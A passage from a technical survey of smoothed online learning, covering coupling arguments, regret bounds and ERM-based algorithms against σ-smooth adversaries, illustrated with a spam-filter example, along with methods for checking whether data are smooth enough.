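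For σ = 1/1,024, T = 10,000 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives a k of about 14,150, or about 141.5 million draws over the whole game. A domain of exactly 1,024 points shows why k has to be this large. The set S may then be a single point, so the adversary can choose each input exactly. The coupling still works because 14,150 uniform draws almost always include all 1,024 points, including the one the adversary chose.

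### Infinite domains and the size of k

The 2021 paper used a general theorem about mixtures to extend the coupling to infinite domains. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, pointed out that the theorem's conditions do not obviously hold. They gave a simpler construction that avoids mixtures and works for every μ.

Their construction uses rejection sampling. Let p be the adversary's distribution, and let r(z) be its density relative to μ, which smoothness limits to at most 1/σ. The experiment draws Z₁, …, Zₖ from μ and keeps each Zᵢ with probability σr(Zᵢ), which is at most 1. It then picks X at random from the kept points, or draws X from p if it kept none. Each kept point has distribution p, because reweighting μ by r gives p. Each draw is kept with probability σ on average, so the probability of keeping none is again (1 −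 σ)ᵏ.

Block and colleagues also proved that no other coupling can succeed with a smaller k. If the adversary draws the input from μ restricted to a set A with μ(A) = σ, the input always lies in A. But k independent draws from μ all miss A with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, and then none of them can equal the input. *Efficient Learning with Smoothed Data*, a tutorial by Block and Shetty (2025), lists coupling by rejection sampling as one of two main technical tools for smoothed data.

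### From the coupling to the regret bound

The coupling lets us bound the disagreements of all classifiers at once. If every input of the adversary is among the kT draws, then no region contains more inputs than draws, even if the region depends on the data. The maximum of D(h) is therefore at most the largest number of draws in any region of disagreement.

The draws are independent and all come from μ, so ordinary VC theory applies to them. Each region has measure at most ε and contains at most εkT draws on average. The regions also have a VC dimension of order d, so the largest count is, on average, at most of order

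εkT + √(εkT · d ln(1/ε)).

Haghtalab and colleagues set k = 10 ln(T)/σ. This makes the failure probability at most T⁻⁹, so failures add almost nothing to the expected regret. They then choose ε so that εkT is of order d ln(1/ε), which makes both terms of the same order. Up to logarithmic factors, this ε is dσ/T. The disagreements then add only order d ln(T/(dσ)) to the regret, and the total is at most of order

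√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

up to factors that grow like the logarithm of a logarithm. With d = 10, T = 10,000 and σ = 1/1,024, and ignoring constants, the first term is about 1,180 and the second about 140.

Replacing each input with thousands of draws affects the regret bound only through a logarithm. The learner can offset a factor of 14,150 in the number of draws by using an ε that is 14,150 times smaller. This adds at most about 9.6d to ln N, and the regret bound grows only with the square root of ln N.

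The coupling proves that the adversary's inputs cannot crowd into a small region, because a larger collection of uniform draws does not. The inputs still need not look uniform, and in Haghtalab's example they all end up in one half of the range. The method therefore works for quantities that can only increase when points are added.

Haghtalab and colleagues also applied the coupling to a problem in which an algorithm must give each arriving vector a plus or minus sign so that the running total stays small. The coupling can't bound the size of the total directly, because additional vectors can cancel earlier ones. They instead used the coupling to bound the probability that a new vector lines up too closely with the current total.

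The regret bound shows what a learner can achieve, but the algorithm behind it is rarely practical. For d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, Haussler's bound allows a cover of about 10⁷⁶ classifiers. Block and colleagues, among others, have designed much faster algorithms whose regret depends more heavily on σ. The learner also has to know μ or be able to draw samples from it. Several works drop this assumption, including *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026).

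### A worst-case game on cells of measure σ

No learner can entirely remove the dependence on σ, because a smooth adversary can still play a coarse version of the worst-case game. For the mail filter with σ = 1/1,024, the range of scores splits into 1,024 cells of width σ. The uniform distribution on a single cell is σ-smooth, so the spammer can choose which cell each score lands in, but not where in the cell.

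If the spammer uses only these distributions and the cut-offs at the lower edges of the cells, the game is the same as the one with 1,024 whole-number cut-offs, where L = 10. A score's position within its cell is random and gives the learner no useful information. The filter's other cut-offs can only improve the benchmark, so they can't reduce the regret. The lower bound of √(LT/8) by Ben-David and colleagues therefore applies, and the spammer can force a regret of about 112 over 10,000 rounds. Combined with the calculation for the grid, this puts the filter's best achievable regret between 112 and 295.

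Haghtalab and colleagues extended the construction to every VC dimension d with dσ ≤ 1. They divide the 1/σ cells into d groups of equal size and give each group its own cut-off, which a classifier can set independently of the others. A set of d + 1 points would have two points in the same group, and a cut-off cannot shatter two points, so the VC dimension is d. The adversary can run a separate binary search in each group. Since a group has 1/(dσ) cells, the searches give

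L = d log₂(1/(dσ))

when the number of cells in a group is a power of two. The regret is therefore at least of order √(Td log(1/(dσ))). For d = 8 and σ = 1/1,024, each group has 128 cells, L is 56, and the adversary can force a regret of about 265 over 10,000 rounds.

As in the unrestricted game, the adversary can fix all of these choices in advance, so the lower bound also holds for oblivious adversaries. The upper bound holds for adaptive adversaries, so in the worst case over classes, adapting to earlier rounds lets a smooth adversary increase regret by at most a logarithmic factor.

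### How much of the Littlestone dimension survives

With smoothing, the spammer in the game on cells can still run a binary search, but can aim reliably for only about log₂(1/σ) levels. This number replaces the infinite Littlestone dimension of real-valued cut-offs, and it grows to about d log₂(1/σ) for a class that combines d independent cut-offs. Substituting d log₂(1/σ) for L in the worst-case regret √(LT) gives the smoothed lower bound.

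The coupling gives a similar upper bound. With high probability, every point in the game is one of the kT uniform draws, so the domain is in effect finite, and the bound L ≤ d log₂(eN/d) applies with N = kT. Since kT is of order T ln(T)/σ, this L is at most of order d log(T/(dσ)), apart from a smaller logarithmic term. For the mail filter, 141.5 million points allow a binary search of at most 27 steps, compared with 10 on the cells.

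Block and colleagues based a second proof of the upper bound on this observation. Their proof does not build a cover or provide a usable algorithm, but it extends to classes that predict real numbers instead of labels. They found that extending the covering argument directly to that setting would give a bound that depends on σ more heavily than necessary.

Some classes have regret bounds without the factor log(1/σ). The worst-case bound of order √(LT) still holds against a smooth adversary, since smoothness only restricts the adversary's choices. Blocklists with at most k addresses have d = L = k, so their regret is at most of order √(kT) however small σ is. The lower bound shows only that for each d, the factor is unavoidable for some class.

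The upper and lower bounds also differ by the factor T inside the upper bound's logarithm. This factor makes little difference when σ is at most 1/T and d is small, because log(T/σ) is then at most twice log(1/σ). It matters more when σ is large and the adversary has less control over the inputs. At σ = 1, where the inputs are independent draws from μ, the upper bound is of order √(dT log(T/d)), while the true order is √(dT).

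## Choosing an algorithm for smoothed data

Running Hedge on a cover gives nearly the lowest possible regret against a smooth adversary, but no computer can run it on 10⁷⁶ classifiers. Practical learners instead search H with an optimization routine, usually some form of ERM. The best method depends on whether the learner knows μ or can draw samples from it, whether some classifier in H fits all the labels, and whether ERM is the only way to search H.

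### ERM alone fails in the worst case

The simplest way to use ERM online is to call it before every prediction and use the classifier with the fewest mistakes so far. This method can fail even with two rules and one repeated message. Suppose H contains only "block everything" and "block nothing", ERM breaks ties in favour of blocking nothing, and the same message arrives every round with alternating labels, starting with spam. Before each spam message the rules are tied, so the filter lets it through. Before each legitimate message "block everything" has one fewer mistake, so the filter blocks it. The filter errs in all T rounds, while each rule errs in only half of them, so the regret is T/2.

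Cleverer uses of ERM avoid this failure, but *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) proves a general limit. The paper assumes the learner has an oracle that finds the best of N classifiers for any weighted list of examples in a single step. With independent data, one call on about log N examples is enough for learning. In the round-by-round game, every algorithm needs a total running time of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, to guarantee an average regret below one half. For N = 2¹⁰⁰, that means about 100 examples with independent data and about 10¹⁵ steps in the round-by-round game.

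The obstacle is purely computational. Weighted voting has low regret on such a class, since its regret grows only logarithmically with N, but its running time is proportional to N. Hazan and Koren also found an algorithm that matches their limit. It has regret of order N^(1/4) √T and takes almost constant time per round.

Hazan and Koren count the length of every list of examples that the learner passes to the oracle as part of the running time. In a comment on their paper, Oded Goldreich noted that it is unclear whether the limit also holds for the number of calls alone.

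### Adding random examples when μ is known

A smooth adversary is partly predictable, and a learner that can sample from μ can use this to avoid the limit. Block and colleagues showed how in 2022, as did Haghtalab, Han and colleagues in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*.

One method, which both groups found, simulates the rest of the game. For every remaining round, the learner draws on the order of log(T)/σ inputs from μ, enough for the coupling to place the adversary's input among them, and labels them by coin flips. It adds these examples to the real history and calls ERM twice, once with the current message labelled as spam and once as legitimate. The learner is more likely to predict the label that H can fit better, and the probability grows with the difference in fit. The regret is of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors. The factor 1/σ appears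 because the learner prepares for about T/σ possible inputs, although only T will occur.

Haghtalab, Han and colleagues improved on this for binary labels with a version of "follow the perturbed leader", a family of methods that run ERM on data with added noise. Before each round, their learner does the following:

1. Draw a random number N from a Poisson distribution with mean n = T/√σ.
2. Draw N inputs from μ and label each by a coin flip.
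3. Run ERM once on these artificial examples together with the real history, and use the resulting classifier for the next message.

For the mail filter with T = 10,000 and σ = 1/1,024, n is 320,000, so the artificial messages far outnumber the real ones.

A comparison with a hypothetical learner shows why this helps. In round t, this learner can use the classifier that the actual learner will choose for round t + 1, after seeing round t's label. Its regret would come only from the artificial examples, which pull ERM away from the best classifier for the real data, and would be of order √(dn). The actual learner is one round behind, so its regret also includes the effect of changes in its choice from one round to the next. The alternating labels increase this additional regret for plain ERM, because each new label reverses its choice.

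With the artificial examples, a single new message has little effect. If we divide the filter's scores into 1,024 cells, each cell receives about 156 artificial spam messages and 156 artificial legitimate ones. Each count typically varies by about 12 from one draw to the next, enough to hide the addition of one real message. The adversary cannot target a region of tiny μ-measure, so it cannot find a region with too few artificial examples. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues proved that adding the new message changes the distribution of the label counts by at most 1/√(nσ), about 0.06 here. The Poisson distribution simplifies this calculation because it makes the counts in different cells independent.

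The proof also has to account for the fact that the next classifier has been trained on the new message and may fit it unusually well. By the coupling, the n artificial examples contain about nσ that look like draws from the adversary's own distribution, ignoring logarithms. The new message is therefore one of many interchangeable examples, and VC theory limits the extra fit to about √(d/(nσ)). Over T rounds, the total cost is of order

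√(dn) + T √(d/(nσ)).

More artificial examples increase the first term and reduce the second. The two are equal at n = T/√σ, where the regret is of order √(dT/√σ), again up to logarithms. For the mail filter, this bound is about 570, compared with about 400 for Hedge on a cover and 3,200 for the method that simulates the future. Block and colleagues also have a method that makes one call per round and gives random Gaussian weights to inputs drawn from μ. Their bound for it is weaker, of order √(dT log(T)/σ), but they extended the approach to real-valued predictions.

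The learner does not need to know σ exactly. It can run several copies of the algorithm, each using a guess for σ twice as large as the last, and combine them with Hedge. Twenty copies cover every σ from one millionth to one and add little regret.

### When σ is extremely small

No choice of n gives the Poisson method a better worst-case rate. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues also proved that any proper learner that accesses H only through ERM needs a total running time above order √(d/σ) to get its regret below order √(T√(d/σ)). This holds because on a domain of 1/σ points with uniform μ, every adversary is σ-smooth, even one that picks each input exactly, so the limit for worst-case sequences applies. They conjecture that no efficient algorithm can improve the factor σ^(−1/4) in the regret.

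For the mail filter, √(1/σ) is 32, so the lower bound on running time has no practical effect, but it matters when inputs have many features. Block and Simchowitz (2022), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions*, give an example in which an adversary picks a point in p dimensions and noise moves it to a random place within a distance r. Relative to the uniform distribution on the unit ball, σ is rᵖ. With r = 0.1 and p = 100, σ is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Its natural logarithm is only about −230, so for halfspaces through the origin, which have d = 100, the bound for Hedge on a cover falls below T after roughly 24,000 rounds, ignoring constants, while the bound for the Poisson method takes about 10⁵² rounds to do so.

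For linear classes, Block and Simchowitz removed this gap under the stronger assumptions that some halfspace fits every label and that μ is uniform, or close to uniform, on the unit ball. The mail filter illustrates the idea. Its learner keeps the interval of cut-offs that fit all labels so far and predicts with the midpoint, so every mistake at least halves the interval. After 24 mistakes, a spammer with σ = 1/1,024 hits the interval with probability at most about 0.00006 per round, so the expected number of mistakes over 10,000 rounds is below 25.

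Choosing the midpoint is essential. Suppose all mail is spam and the learner instead uses the highest cut-off that fits the data, which ERM also allows. The spammer aims each message at the window of width 1/1,024 just below the current cut-off. Every message gets through and lowers the cut-off by half a window on average, so the filter makes about 2,000 mistakes.

In p dimensions, the learner keeps the set of weight vectors that fit all labels and predicts with the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside it. Each mistake shrinks this ellipsoid's volume to at most 8/9 of its previous value. A halfspace through the origin then makes at most

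136 p ln p + 34 ln(T/(σδ)) + 56

mistakes with probability at least 1 − δ. With p = 100, σ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.05, this is about 71,000 mistakes in a million rounds. Every learner must make at least order p + log(T/σ), so the method is optimal up to constants and a factor of log p. The running time is polynomial in T and p.

If some labels are wrong, the ellipsoid method may discard the best halfspace. As an alternative, Block and Simchowitz offer the Perceptron, a classical algorithm that adjusts its weights after each mistake. It tolerates label errors and needs smoothness only along single directions, but its mistake bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of log T.

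### What the learner loses without μ

The midpoint of an interval of scores is a good choice only if μ is spread evenly over the interval. If the learner does not know μ, the adversary can place almost all of μ on scores the learner has no reason to expect.

Suppose the spammer secretly picks 2,500 labels by coin flips and records the matching path of a binary search, which gives 2,500 hidden scores between 0 and 1. The base measure gives the score 0 a mass of 1/1,024 and splits the rest equally among the hidden scores. With σ = 1/1,024, the spammer may choose any one hidden score with probability up to 0.409. The spammer uses each hidden score in turn for four rounds. In each round, it sends a message with that score with probability 0.4 and otherwise sends a legitimate message with score 0.

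Each hidden score has an 87% chance of appearing during its four rounds. When a score first appears, the learner errs with probability one half, because a fair coin flip determined its label and nothing seen so far depends on that flip. Over 10,000 rounds the filter makes about 1,090 mistakes on average, even though a single cut-off fits all the labels. A learner given μ could list every score that might appear. These scores allow only 2,502 different cut-offs, so that learner would make at most 11 mistakes.

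The same calculation explains the general rate. With m hidden scores, the spammer has T/m rounds for each and can send it with probability about 1/(σm) in each of those rounds. Each hidden score therefore appears about T/(σm²) times, which is at least once if m is at most √(T/σ), so the learner can be surprised about √(T/σ) times. When μ is known, the possible inputs are in effect a finite set that the learner can prepare for, and a binary search through this set takes a number of steps only logarithmic in its size. This is why not knowing μ replaces log(1/σ) with 1/σ under the square root.

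Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, proved a lower bound of this order for every VC dimension. For some class with VC dimension d, any learner that does not know μ can be forced to make at least

min( √(dT(1 − σ)/σ)/12, T/24 )

mistakes on average, even in the realizable setting. In the extreme case where T is at most 1/σ, every round can bring a new hidden score. Block and colleagues had already shown that the regret for cut-offs is then at least T/2.

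The mail filter example needs scores with about 2,500 binary digits. With 64-bit scores, binary search would limit the filter to 64 mistakes, even without knowledge of μ.

Partial knowledge of μ also helps. If the learner has a finite list of candidates for μ, it can run one algorithm for each and combine their predictions with Hedge. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 rounds, this adds at most about 186 to the regret of the algorithm that uses the correct candidate.

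### ERM and R-Cover

In the realizable setting, plain ERM works without knowing μ or σ. Adam Block, Alexander Rakhlin and Abhishek Shetty proved this in 2024, also for noisy numerical labels whose average is given by some member of the class. Later papers describe their rate differently. Blanchard quotes a bound of order √(dT)/σ, while *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) treats ERM as optimal up to logarithmic factors, with regret of order √(dT/σ). For the mail filter, the first bound is over 100,000, which is useless because there are only 10,000 rounds, and the second is about 3,200.

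ERM's guarantee does not extend to the agnostic setting, as the example with alternating labels shows. That example has only one possible input, so σ is 1 and the adversary has no control over the inputs.

Blanchard's R-Cover was the first method with sublinear regret in the agnostic setting when μ is unknown. The learner cannot build a cover under μ, so R-Cover relies on a recursive construction of covers that does not require μ or σ. It is a proper learner, and its adaptive regret is at most of order

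ln^(5/2)(T) √(dT/σ).

Together with the lower bound, this determines the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. At T = 10,000, ln^(5/2)(T) is about 257. If the hidden constant is 1, then for d = 1 and σ = 1/1,024 the bound falls below T only after about six billion rounds. R-Cover also isn't designed to run efficiently with an ERM routine.

### Gaussian noise on past messages

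In October 2026, Voitovych and colleagues found a method for the agnostic setting that makes only one ERM call per round and does not need to know μ, σ or T. It is another version of follow the perturbed leader, but it adds noise to messages that have already arrived, so it does not have to draw new inputs from μ.

Write +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, both for labels and for predictions. Before round t, the learner draws a fresh standard normal number Gₛ for each past message xₛ, and picks the classifier f in H that maximizes

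the sum over s < t of (yₛ − Gₛ) f(xₛ).

This algorithm is ordinary ERM with added noise. The noise gives each past message a random weight and has about a 16% chance of reversing its label for that round. The learner therefore needs an ERM routine that accepts weighted examples.

On the alternating labels, this small change reduces the filter's regret over 10,000 rounds from 5,000 to about 40. Plain ERM follows a lead of even a single message, but the total noise after t − 1 rounds has a standard deviation of √(t − 1), so the filter's predictions soon become almost fair coin flips.

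For every class with finite d and every σ-smooth adversary, including adaptive ones, the expected regret is at most of order

d log²(2T/σ) √(T/σ).

The proof compares the method with a second learner that exists only in the analysis. This learner uses the same noisy data to take a weighted vote over a finite cover of H. The cover depends on μ and σ, but the method never has to build it.

The first step shows that the two learners make similar predictions. The real learner maximizes the sum above over H, while the vote maximizes a weighted average of that sum over the cover, plus a bonus for spreading its weight over many classifiers. The cover is close to H and the bonus is at most the logarithm of the cover's size, so the two maxima differ by at most order d log(2T/σ). Each learner's prediction on xₛ measures how fast its maximum changes with Gₛ. Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables,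 therefore turns the bound on the difference in maxima into a bound on the differences in average predictions. The squares of these differences, summed over all past messages, are at most of order d² log²(2T/σ).

Two learners that agree on the past might still disagree on the next message. The proof limits how often this happens with a "surprise lemma". Let V be the sum, over all rounds, of the squared differences on the messages before that round. Up to logarithms, the differences on the new messages then add up to at most order

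√(V/σ) + √(dT/σ).

Since V is at most about Td², the total is of order d√(T/σ). With hidden scores, two learners can agree on every old score and still disagree whenever a new one appears, so some dependence on 1/σ is unavoidable here.

The second step bounds the regret of the vote. In standard proofs for weighted voting, each mistake multiplies a classifier's weight by a factor that approaches 1 as T grows. Here the factor is constant, so the standard bound is useless. Voitovych and colleagues instead bound the regret by the amount of disagreement within the vote. They show that the Gaussian noise keeps this disagreement small on past messages, then apply the surprise lemma again to extend the result to new ones. The vote's regret is of order √(dT/σ), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors, so the extra factor √d in the final bound comes entirely from the first step.

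It is not known whether the method itself needs this factor, though a refined analysis removes it in the realizable setting. Gon Buzaglo and Elad Hazan independently analysed nearly the same method for independent inputs with adversarial labels, the case σ = 1, and obtained a bound of order √(dT) up to logarithmic factors. According to Voitovych and colleagues, that proof relies heavily on independence. A natural way to extend it would be to apply the surprise lemma to the regions where near-optimal classifiers disagree, but these regions can have infinite VC dimension even when d = 1.

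Voitovych and colleagues first had a weaker bound, of order T^(3/4) d^(1/4)/√σ, for a different algorithm. The AI model GPT-6 Astra then proposed the Gaussian version, and they completed the proof with its help. Even the new bound is informative only for long sequences. With d = 1, σ = 1/1,024 and a hidden constant of 1, it falls below T only after about 600 million rounds. The figure of 3,200 mistakes in 10,000 rounds illustrates the rate without the logarithms, so it is not a guarantee for a filter of that size.

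### Adaptive benchmarks for numerical predictions

The classification bounds for R-Cover and the Gaussian method hold for adaptive regret, which compares the learner with the best classifier for the data that occurred. A bound on oblivious regret can be much weaker. Suppose one coin flip decides whether all mail will be spam or all of it legitimate. "Block everything" and "block nothing" each make T/2 mistakes on average, as does a filter that guesses at random in every round, so the filter has zero oblivious regret. Its adaptive regret is T/2, because one of the two rules always makes no mistakes.

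For numerical predictions, such as an estimate of the probability that a message is spam, Blanchard could bound only oblivious regret when μ is unknown. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* gives an algorithm for squared error, Hedge-Cover, whose adaptive regret when μ is unknown is of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithms. Here d is the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for numerical functions. The bound also allows past labels to carry information about future inputs, which the other proofs for unknown μ exclude. For linear predictors with at least two features, a lower bound of order √(dT(1/σ − 1)) matches this upper bound when T is large.

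Hedge-Cover extends the idea behind the agnostic version of SOA. Each expert uses the first function in a fixed ordering that fits its own earlier predictions to predict, except in certain rounds when it takes its prediction from a list. Smoothness limits how many of these corrections an expert needs to reproduce the best function. The algorithm serves as a proof of what is possible, but it is impractical because it uses about 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰ experts for 10,000 rounds.

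Voitovych and colleagues offer a more practical option for numerical predictions. In round t, their learner repeats the Gaussian method t times with fresh noise and averages the results. Its adaptive regret is of order d√(T/σ) for classes whose complexity grows slowly at fine scales. The method also works for convex losses other than squared error. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes about 50 million ERM calls.

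### Rates and lower bounds

The table omits constants and most logarithmic factors. The lower bounds hold for the hardest class of a given dimension, so a particular class may be easier.

| What the learner knows about μ | Labels | Method | ERM calls per round | Regret | Known lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sample from μ | Any | Hedge on a cover | None, but the cover is usually too large | √(dT log(T/(dσ))) | √(dT log(1/(dσ))) |
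| Can sample from μ | Any | Simulated future | 2 | √(dT/σ) | √(dT log(1/(dσ))) |
| Can sample from μ | Any | Poisson number of random examples | 1 | √(dT/√σ) | √(dT/√σ) for this method; √(T√(d/σ)) for proper ERM-based learners with total time below √(d/σ) |
| Uniform on the unit ball in p dimensions | Some halfspace fits all | Centre of the largest ellipsoid | None | p log p + log(T/σ) | p + log(T/σ) |
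| Nothing | Realizable | ERM | 1 | √(dT/σ) | √(dT/σ) |
| Nothing | Any | R-Cover | Not designed for ERM | √(dT/σ) | √(dT/σ) |
| Nothing | Any | Gaussian noise on past messages | 1 | d√(T/σ) | √(dT/σ) |
| Nothing | Numerical, squared error | Hedge-Cover | Not designed for ERM | √(dT/σ) | √(dT(1/σ − 1)) |

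## Checking whether the data are smooth enough

The bounds for smoothed data depend on σ, but a designer usually knows a noise level instead. In high dimensions, even strong noise corresponds to an extremely small σ. For some data, no positive σ exists, either because μ is a poor choice or because no base measure would work.

### From a noise level to σ

Suppose the adversary picks a point z in n dimensions and Gaussian noise of scale s then moves it. The density of the result is highest at z, where it equals 1/(s√(2π))ⁿ. A uniform μ on a domain of volume V has density 1/V everywhere. Dividing the second density by the first gives

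σ = (s√(2π))ⁿ / V.

For a single score between 0 and 1, noise of scale 0.01 gives a σ of about 0.025. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so V is again 1. Even with strong noise of scale s = 0.25, each value multiplies σ by 0.627, and the natural logarithm of 1/σ is about 1,436.

This figure is too optimistic, because the noise pushes many values below 0 or above 1, where μ has no mass. At s = 0.5 the formula would give a σ above 1, which is impossible. A better μ covers every point the noise can reach, with a density proportional to the highest density the adversary can produce there. For one pixel value, that highest density is 1.596 between 0 and 1, and it falls off as half of a bell curve on each side. The total area under it is 1.596 + 1 = 2.596, so σ is 1/2.596 per value. For the whole image, log(1/σ) is 3,072 × ln 2.596, or about 2,930. No other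 μ gives a larger σ, because the density of μ must be at least σ times the highest density at every point, and the total mass of μ is 1.

A linear classifier on these images has d = 3,073. Ignoring constants, the bound √(dT log(1/σ)) falls below T only after about 9 million rounds and guarantees an average regret of 5% only after 3.6 billion. With independent data, 1.2 million examples would be enough for the same accuracy. The bounds for the general ERM-based methods give no useful guarantee here. For example, √(dT/σ) falls below T only after about 10¹²⁷⁶ rounds.

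An adversary that sets every pixel without noise is also σ-smooth if the images use 8-bit values. There are 256³⁰⁷² such images, and relative to the uniform distribution on them, log(1/σ) is about 17,035. Noise with a scale of 64 grey levels reduces log(1/σ) by a factor of less than six. Checking smoothness for digital data therefore means checking how small σ is.

### What a record of past inputs can show

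Past inputs can refute a claimed σ but cannot confirm it, because each round reveals only one draw from that round's distribution. Suppose an adversary draws 10,000 uniform scores before the game and then plays them in order. The record looks exactly like independent uniform data, but the adversary knows every score in advance and can choose labels with the later scores in mind. Evidence for σ therefore has to come from knowing where the noise comes from. The noise must enter after the adversary chooses, and the adversary must be unable to predict or undo it.

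To refute a claimed σ, we can count how many inputs land in a small set A that we chose before looking at the data. Each input lands there with probability at most μ(A)/σ. With uniform μ and σ = 1/1,024, a window of width 0.00001 should receive at most about 102 of 10,000 scores on average. A count of 150 would be almost five standard deviations above that limit.

If μ has no point masses, a single exact repeat rules out every σ, because repeats then have probability zero. Real mail contains many repeats, since spammers reuse templates. If the templates come from a fixed list of k, we can solve this problem by choosing a new μ that puts half of its mass on the list, in equal shares, and distributes the other half as before. The new σ is the smaller of σ/2 and 1/(2k). With 1,000 templates, σ falls from 1/1,024 to 1/2,048, which adds only 0.69 to log(1/σ). More generally, if a new base measure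 gives every set at least c times its old mass, the new σ is at least cσ. Block and Simchowitz report that changing the base measure in this way adds a log(1/c) term to their logarithmic bounds.

Clipping noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 also creates point masses. A pixel that started at 0 is still exactly 0 with probability one half after noise and clipping, but a uniform μ gives that event probability zero. A base measure with a mass of 0.193 at each end of the range, and the rest spread evenly between them, restores the σ of 1/2.596 per value. This works because fixed processing after the noise never reduces σ, provided μ goes through the same processing.

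The same rule helps with data on a low-dimensional surface. Suppose a program renders images from 50 settings, and the adversary can control each setting only to within a tenth of its range. The images lie on a surface of at most 50 dimensions, which has no volume in the space of all images, so no σ works for a uniform μ. If μ is instead the distribution of images rendered from random settings, log(1/σ) is at most 50 ln 10, or about 115. ERM and R-Cover don't require knowledge of the surface, but their bounds contain 1/σ rather than its logarithm, and here 1/σ can be up to 10⁵⁰.

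| Data | Base measure | log(1/σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Mail scores aimed to within 1/1,024, plus 1,000 known templates | Half uniform, half on the templates | 7.6 |
| Images rendered from 50 roughly controlled settings | Images from random settings | 115 |
| Images with noise of scale 0.25, clipped or not | Matched to the highest possible density | 2,930 |
| 8-bit images without noise | Uniform on all images | 17,035 |
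| Real-valued scores that the adversary sets exactly | None works | Infinite |

The last row shows when changing μ cannot help. If the adversary can repeat any real-valued score, μ must give every score a mass of at least σ, but at most 1/σ scores can have that much mass. The same problem arises if the adversary can choose among infinitely many surfaces that do not overlap, such as all vertical lines in a square.

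### An exact condition on the distribution family

Blanchard and colleagues turned this kind of counting into an exact condition for learning. Let P be the distribution family, the set of distributions the adversary may choose from. P is generalized smooth if there are a base measure μ and a non-decreasing function ρ, with ρ(ε) approaching 0 as ε does, such that

p(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A)) for every p in P and every set A.

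Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(ε) = ε/σ. The general version also allows densities with infinitely high peaks. For example, suppose a spammer's score overshoots its target by U², where U is uniform between 0 and 1, and scores above 1 wrap around to 0. The score lands within 0.0001 above the target with probability 1%. The family of score distributions, one for each target, is not smooth in the ordinary sense for any σ and μ. Each of the 1/ε disjoint intervals of width ε has probability √ε under some target, so μ would have to give each interval mass at least σ√ε. The total would be at least σ/√ε, which exceeds 1 when ε < σ². But with uniform μ, the family is generalized smooth with ρ(ε) = √ε.

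Blanchard and colleagues proved that P allows learning of every class with finite VC dimension, against adaptive adversaries and with arbitrary labels, exactly when P is generalized smooth.

The proof that the condition is sufficient takes a δ-cover of H under μ, with δ small enough that ρ(δ) is at most ε. Every classifier then differs from its proxy in the cover with probability at most ε under every distribution in P. Running Hedge on this cover is enough against an oblivious adversary. For adaptive adversaries, the proof replaces an input with a dummy whenever the density of its distribution relative to μ exceeds ρ(ε)/ε at that input. This changes at most a fraction ρ(ε) of the inputs on average. The resulting distributions are σ-smooth with σ = ε/(2ρ(ε)), so guarantees for ordinary smoothness apply.

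The proof that the condition is necessary starts with a family in which infinitely many disjoint sets can each receive probability ε. The adversary assigns one set to each rational number and uses that number as the set's score. The cut-offs on these scores form a class with d = 1, and the adversary runs a binary search by aiming each input at the set in the middle of the remaining interval. An input that misses might land in another set and help the learner locate the hidden cut-off. To prevent this, the adversary makes each new interval so narrow that the earlier inputs had little chance of landing in it. The learner then makes at least εT/8 mistakes on average, even though one cut-off fits all the labels.

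If no such infinite collection of sets exists, we can build a base measure from P. For a fixed ε, we collect distributions one at a time, adding a new one whenever it gives some set probability at least ε while those already collected give that set very little. If this process never ended, we could trim the sets until they were disjoint and each still had probability at least ε/2, which we have ruled out. So finitely many distributions are enough for each ε. We take μ to be a weighted mixture of these finite collections for smaller and smaller ε.

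The adversary in this proof uses only classes that behave like cut-offs under some ordering of the inputs. If a learner's mistake rate on each such class approaches zero, even if the speed depends on the adversary, then P must be generalized smooth. Every class with finite d then has a regret bound for finite T.

Success in the limit is much easier for some other classes. For rational cut-offs on ordinary scores, a learner can list all the cut-offs and use the first one that fits the labels so far. If the correct cut-off is kth on the list, the learner makes fewer than k mistakes, even against an unrestricted adversary. But k can be arbitrarily large, so this gives no guarantee for a fixed number of rounds.

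### Counting the regions an adversary can hit

The fragmentation number N(ε) is the largest number of disjoint sets that can each have probability at least ε under some distribution in P, possibly a different one for each set. P is generalized smooth exactly when N(ε) is finite for every ε > 0. N(ε) is at most 1/(σε) for a σ-smooth family, and it equals 1/ε², rounded down, for the overshooting spammer.

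If the learner knows P, Blanchard and colleagues bound the regret for every class with VC dimension d by order

√(dT ln(T·N(ε))) + εT,

where ε can take whatever value makes the bound smallest. For the overshooting spammer with d = 1 and T = 10,000, choosing ε = 0.001 gives N = 1,000,000 and a bound of about 490, ignoring constants.

They also proved a lower bound. For every ε with N(ε) ≥ 3d, there is a class with VC dimension at most d on which even an oblivious adversary can force a regret of order

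min( √(εdT ln(N(ε)/d)), εT ).

Both bounds depend on N only through its logarithm. The known bounds for learners that do not know P are weaker and grow with a power of N. Against the overshooting spammer, ERM with realizable labels and R-Cover with arbitrary labels have bounds of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √T when P is known.

The lower bound also shows that the noisy images are difficult whichever μ we choose. The adversary can divide the 3,072 values into 768 groups of four and set each group to all 0s or all 1s. Averaging over a group halves the noise scale to 0.125, so the average lands on the wrong side of 0.5 with probability about 0.00003. All 768 averages land on the correct side with probability above 97%. The adversary can therefore choose any one of 2⁷⁶⁸ disjoint regions and hit it with that probability, so ln N(0.97) is at least 532. For the hardest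 class with d = 3,073, the average regret stays above 5% for about 600 million rounds, again ignoring constants.

### Weaker conditions for a particular class

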